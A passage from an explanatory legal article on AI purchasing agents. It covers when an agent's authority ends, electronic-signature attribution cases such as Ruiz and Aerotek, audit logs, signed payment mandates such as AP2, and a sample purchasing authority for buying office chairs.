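Deciding what to tell the seller is harder. Disclosing a limit protects the firm against claims of apparent authority, but a seller who knows the firm will pay $200 has little reason to offer the chairs at $190. The firm can keep its price limit private and still get much of the protection by disclosing a limit on the total and the name of somebody who can approve more.

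### When the authority ends

Sections 3.06 to 3.10 of the Restatement list the ways a legal agent's actual authority can end. It ends on any agreed date, or when the agent should realise that the principal no longer wants the act done. If the finance director buys 50 chairs at an auction, a human assistant who hears about it will stop looking for chairs, but an AI agent may never be told. An expiry date at least limits how long the agent can keep working from an old plan.

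A principal can withdraw authority at any time, even after promising not to, but may have to pay compensation for breaking the promise. The safest way to withdraw an AI agent's authority is to tell it to stop, cancel its login and means of payment, and then check for orders already in progress.

Apparent authority can continue after the firm withdraws the agent's actual authority, unless the firm also tells its regular sellers. An expiry date avoids this problem if the seller knows the date. A seller who learned in December that the agent's authority would end on 31 January could not reasonably rely on that authority in February.

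A consumer or a sole trader may die while an AI agent is still shopping for them. Traditionally, death ended an agent's authority at once, which was hard on people who had dealt with the agent in good faith. Under section 3.07, death ends actual authority only when the agent has notice of it or, as against a particular seller, when that seller has notice. Apparent authority can also outlast the principal. An estate might therefore have to pay for groceries that an AI agent ordered after the person died. It is unclear how software could have notice of a death, and the relatives may not know that the agent exists. Anyone who gives an AI agent continuing access to money should tell someone they trust how to switch it off.

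Similarly, under section 3.08, authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal's loss of mental capacity is permanent or that a court has declared the principal incapable. The main exception is a durable power of attorney, a document that lets a chosen representative keep acting after that point. The representative must be a legal person, so someone who wants software to keep paying their bills if they develop dementia should appoint a human who can use the software.

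### How a court decides who signed

Under UETA, a party can prove in any way that an electronic signature was a particular person's act, including by showing that a security procedure reliably identifies the signer. Courts in California and Texas reached opposite results when they applied this rule to employees who denied signing arbitration agreements.

In Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group (2014), a service technician sued his employer over unpaid overtime and other wages. The employer produced an arbitration agreement with his electronic signature, dated 21 September 2011. According to Midpage's *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto*, a digest of the case, an employee swore that Ruiz had signed it, while Ruiz said that he did not recall signing and would not have agreed to such terms. National Law Review's *A Fact-Intensive Inquiry* (2025) adds that the company described a unique login and password for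 new employees' paperwork, but its witness did not explain how this showed that Ruiz had made the signature. The California Court of Appeal refused to send his claims to arbitration.

In *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2021), the staffing company Aerotek could explain step by step how its online hiring system worked. It had used the system to hire four men for a construction project. Each man received an email with a unique link, then created a user ID, a password and security questions. The software recorded the time of nearly every action and would not accept an application until the applicant had signed every document, including an arbitration agreement. Aerotek could not alter the forms afterwards.

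Aerotek dismissed the men, and they sued for racial discrimination. They swore they had completed the application but never seen the arbitration agreement. Aerotek's records showed, for example, that one of them signed the agreement at 6:42 p.m. and submitted his application a minute later. A manager who had helped design the system demonstrated it in court and testified that nobody could finish the application without signing, but the trial judge believed the men.

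The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision, with one judge dissenting. Once Aerotek had proved its security procedures, the men had to show how their signatures could have got onto the document unless they had signed it. They could have asked for forensic tests of the software, but they offered only their denials. This rule is hard on a dismissed worker who cannot afford an expert. But these men, unlike Ruiz, had admitted using a system that, on the evidence, made it impossible to skip the document.

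Later California cases also depended on the details. In 2016 an employer won after describing private login details and a password that the employee had to choose before signing anything. In 2021 another lost because there were no individual logins and one employee may have entered data for as many as 20 colleagues. In 2024 a third lost because the disputed agreement had no date, time or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), although the employee's other forms had one. The National Law Review article says this last ruling requires employers to eliminate even imaginary doubt. That seems exaggerated, since the appeal court largely deferred to the trial judge's view of a document with obvious gaps.

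### What the log should show

The Texas court reasoned that if only one person's secret credentials could have created a record, the record is attributable to that person. That reasoning fails if the manager gives her password to an AI agent, because the log then shows only that one of them acted. The agent should have its own login so that the firm can show which steps the manager took herself, though the firm may still have to pay for what the agent orders.

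A useful log answers five questions:

- **Who approved the task?** It should name a person, not a department or a shared account, and the firm should be able to show that this person had power to approve the purchase.
- **What did they approve?** It should contain the exact text and limits that were on the screen. Goodwin warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough unless the record shows what the person reviewed.
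- **When?** It should give the time of the approval and of every later change, so that nobody can confuse a limit set in March with one set in June.
- **With what credential?** It should identify the login, device or cryptographic key behind each step, and whether a person or the AI agent was using it.
- **What did the agent then do?** It should contain the order, the seller's reply, any terms the agent accepted and the version of the software.

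Aerotek's manager could testify that the application had not changed since the men used it. A firm could rarely say that about an AI agent a year later, which is why the version matters. Even the same model may respond differently when someone demonstrates it in court. The firm therefore needs a record made at the time, which its own staff cannot edit, and a witness who can explain it. Aerotek's witness was not an IT expert, but she knew the system well.

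The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that logs should also record why an agent took each step. These explanations may help find a fault, but they are weaker evidence than the order itself, because an AI model can generate a plausible reason that had little effect on what it did.

### Signed mandates

A log kept by the firm does not help a seller that cannot see it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that sellers had no accepted way to prove that a customer disputing a card payment had authorised an AI agent to make it. Without a way to prove this, sellers would probably use their fraud controls to block agents.

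Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an attempt to supply that proof. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an AI agent may do. If the firm and the furniture shop both used the version in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The AI agent turns the manager's request into two draft mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Both are "open", meaning that they contain limits instead of a finished order.
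2. A separate screen, which must run on ordinary code without an AI model, shows the manager the drafts, and she signs them. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so another program cannot use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.
3. The agent finds 50 chairs at $190, and the shop sends it a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order. They contain a code calculated from the shop's description, so a later change to the description would be obvious.
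5. The shop checks the order against the checkout mandate. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate, as does the card network if there is one. If the order breaks a limit, they must reject it.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, which the parties can produce with the mandates in a dispute.

If the manager prefers to approve the finished basket, she signs the closed mandates herself.

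This would prevent many of the arguments about exceeding instructions, because an order for 60 chairs should fail at the checkout. A shop that accepted it anyway could hardly say it believed the agent had authority. The firm may not have to reveal its top price to the shop. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, says the budget belongs in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies handling the payment.

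A court could treat the mandates as a security procedure under UETA, and after Aerotek a Texas judge might give them great weight. But a mandate could be as unreliable a summary as one of the White House "blurbs", because the AI agent writes the first draft and AP2 does not regulate how the agent turns the conversation into a mandate. The manager's signature fixes this only if she reads the draft carefully.

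A valid mandate also does not show that she understood the purchase. A lack of understanding will rarely release the firm from an ordinary contract, because people are usually bound by documents they sign without understanding them. Understanding matters more when a consumer says the screen was misleading, or when the law required someone to check the facts personally.

AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep the mandates or how to use them to resolve a dispute. It does not yet cover an agent that passes its task to another agent. It applies to purchases at a checkout, so it would not stop an AI agent from agreeing to a price by email.

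### The card networks and other credentials

Visa identifies the AI agent and the cardholder separately. Its Trusted Agent Protocol and a directory of agents help shops recognise a verified agent, and its Payment Passkeys authenticate the cardholder. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making live purchases from independent sellers in Europe, with more than 30 card issuers taking part. These checks provide good evidence that a known agent was acting for a known customer, but they cannot show that the agent chose what the customer would have wanted.

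Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to AP2. It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase in one record (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). According to the Legal Context Protocol, a separate project, the card issuer signs the identity part, which lasts about a year, and the user signs the part with the limits. The record can show that a purchase was within the signed limits, but not that the limits matched what the user meant.

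A signed spending limit is not much use by itself when it covers the total of several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an AI agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase, for $70, is within the limit, and the next two may be as well, but a fourth could exceed it even though the card credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has proposed a shared service where payment companies could look up what the consumer authorised and track it over time.

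These schemes mainly concern payments. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a more general credential, based on the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the AI agent, and a third, issued on the user's authority, links the two and states what the agent may do and for how long. An email service or a supplier could check all three before dealing with the agent. The credential would suit negotiation better than a payment mandate does, but a permission such as "may negotiate for chairs" is still vague even when it is signed.

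None of this was a settled standard by late 2026. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*), and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the Alliance set up two working groups in April to develop common rules. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* project page lists it as a draft, version 0.1. EMVCo's proposal is also a draft and was open for public comment until 30 September.

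Companies are also trying to connect the competing systems. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make agent protocols interoperable, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). Meta, Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and others are writing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, wrote in September that how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction was still unresolved, and called for users to be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

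A firm buying chairs this winter therefore cannot assume that its seller will read a mandate, so it should also state its limits in plain words.

### A sample authority for the chairs

The firm could give its AI agent the following text, after adapting it to local law:

| Clause | Dispute it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Buy office chairs for the firm. You may open a customer account and arrange delivery. Do not agree to finance, maintenance, subscriptions or anything else. | The agent accepted an extra contract |
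| 2. Buy no more than 50 chairs across all orders, at no more than $200 each. Spend no more than $10,000 in total, including delivery but not sales tax. | The agent bought too many chairs, paid too much or ordered twice |
| 3. You may choose the seller, model and colour. The chairs must be new and adjustable in height. | The firm dislikes the chairs |
| 4. Get the office manager's approval of the exact order before you accept a substitute or use a seller that is new to us. No reply means no. | Somebody says that the firm approved an unusual order |
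| 5. Before you agree to anything, send the seller this notice: "Our purchasing software may spend up to $10,000 with you before tax, until 31 January 2027. Only our office manager can approve more." | The seller claims apparent authority |
| 6. Stop when you have bought 50 chairs, when the office manager tells you to, or on 31 January 2027, whichever comes first. | The agent ordered after its authority ended |
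| 7. Use only the login and card issued to you. Save this text, every approval, the order and the seller's replies in the firm's locked log. | Nobody can prove who did what |
| 8. Do not accept a clause that sends disputes to arbitration unless the office manager approves it. | The parties disagree about who should hear the case |

The notice in clause 5 does not mention the $200 limit, so the seller cannot simply raise its price to that level. But if the agent orders 40 chairs at $240 each, the $9,600 bill is within the only limit the seller knows about, and the firm will probably have to pay. A firm that cares more about certainty than about bargaining should disclose both limits.

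Under clause 3, the firm gives up its right to object to the colour later so that the agent can finish the job without asking about it.

The AI agent may still fail to follow the text or to send the notice. The firm should back up the limits with controls that the agent cannot change, such as a spending limit on the card, and should email the notice directly to any seller it already uses.

### A place to settle the dispute

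Even for a firm with a clear authority and a good log, suing over one wrong order may cost more than the chairs. In *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association and was once Chief Justice of Michigan, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that commerce between AI agents needs its own legal machinery. According to AAA-ICDR, they reason that ordinary online shopping became dependable because businesses built legal and practical systems around human consent. AI agents deal much faster and with fewer people involved, and McCormack and Hoffman doubt that the market will produce suitable systems on its own. They want the companies building these agents to design those systems now, before courts improvise.

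Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) describes several risks of buying through AI agents. An agent can repeat one error across thousands or even millions of transactions, which could lead to class actions. Proving what an agent agreed to may be difficult without reliable records. Some agents may also pay with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. Those payments can be irreversible, so a judgment two years later is not much help if the seller no longer exists.

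The point about repeated errors is the most persuasive. If a fault makes an AI agent overpay by $40 on each of 10,000 purchases, hardly any buyer will sue alone, but a standard procedure could use the same logs to decide every claim. But McCormack's organisation sells arbitration, so it would benefit if companies followed her advice. Arbitration is also usually private and does not create binding precedents, so moving these disputes out of court could leave the law on AI agents unclear for longer.

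Arbitration also requires an agreement to arbitrate. Ruiz and the men who sued Aerotek disputed whether they had made one before any court considered the wage and discrimination claims. If an AI agent clicks "I agree" on a shop's terms, it may accept an arbitration clause that nobody at the firm has seen, and the firm could spend months arguing about who should hear the case before anyone considers the dispute over the chairs.
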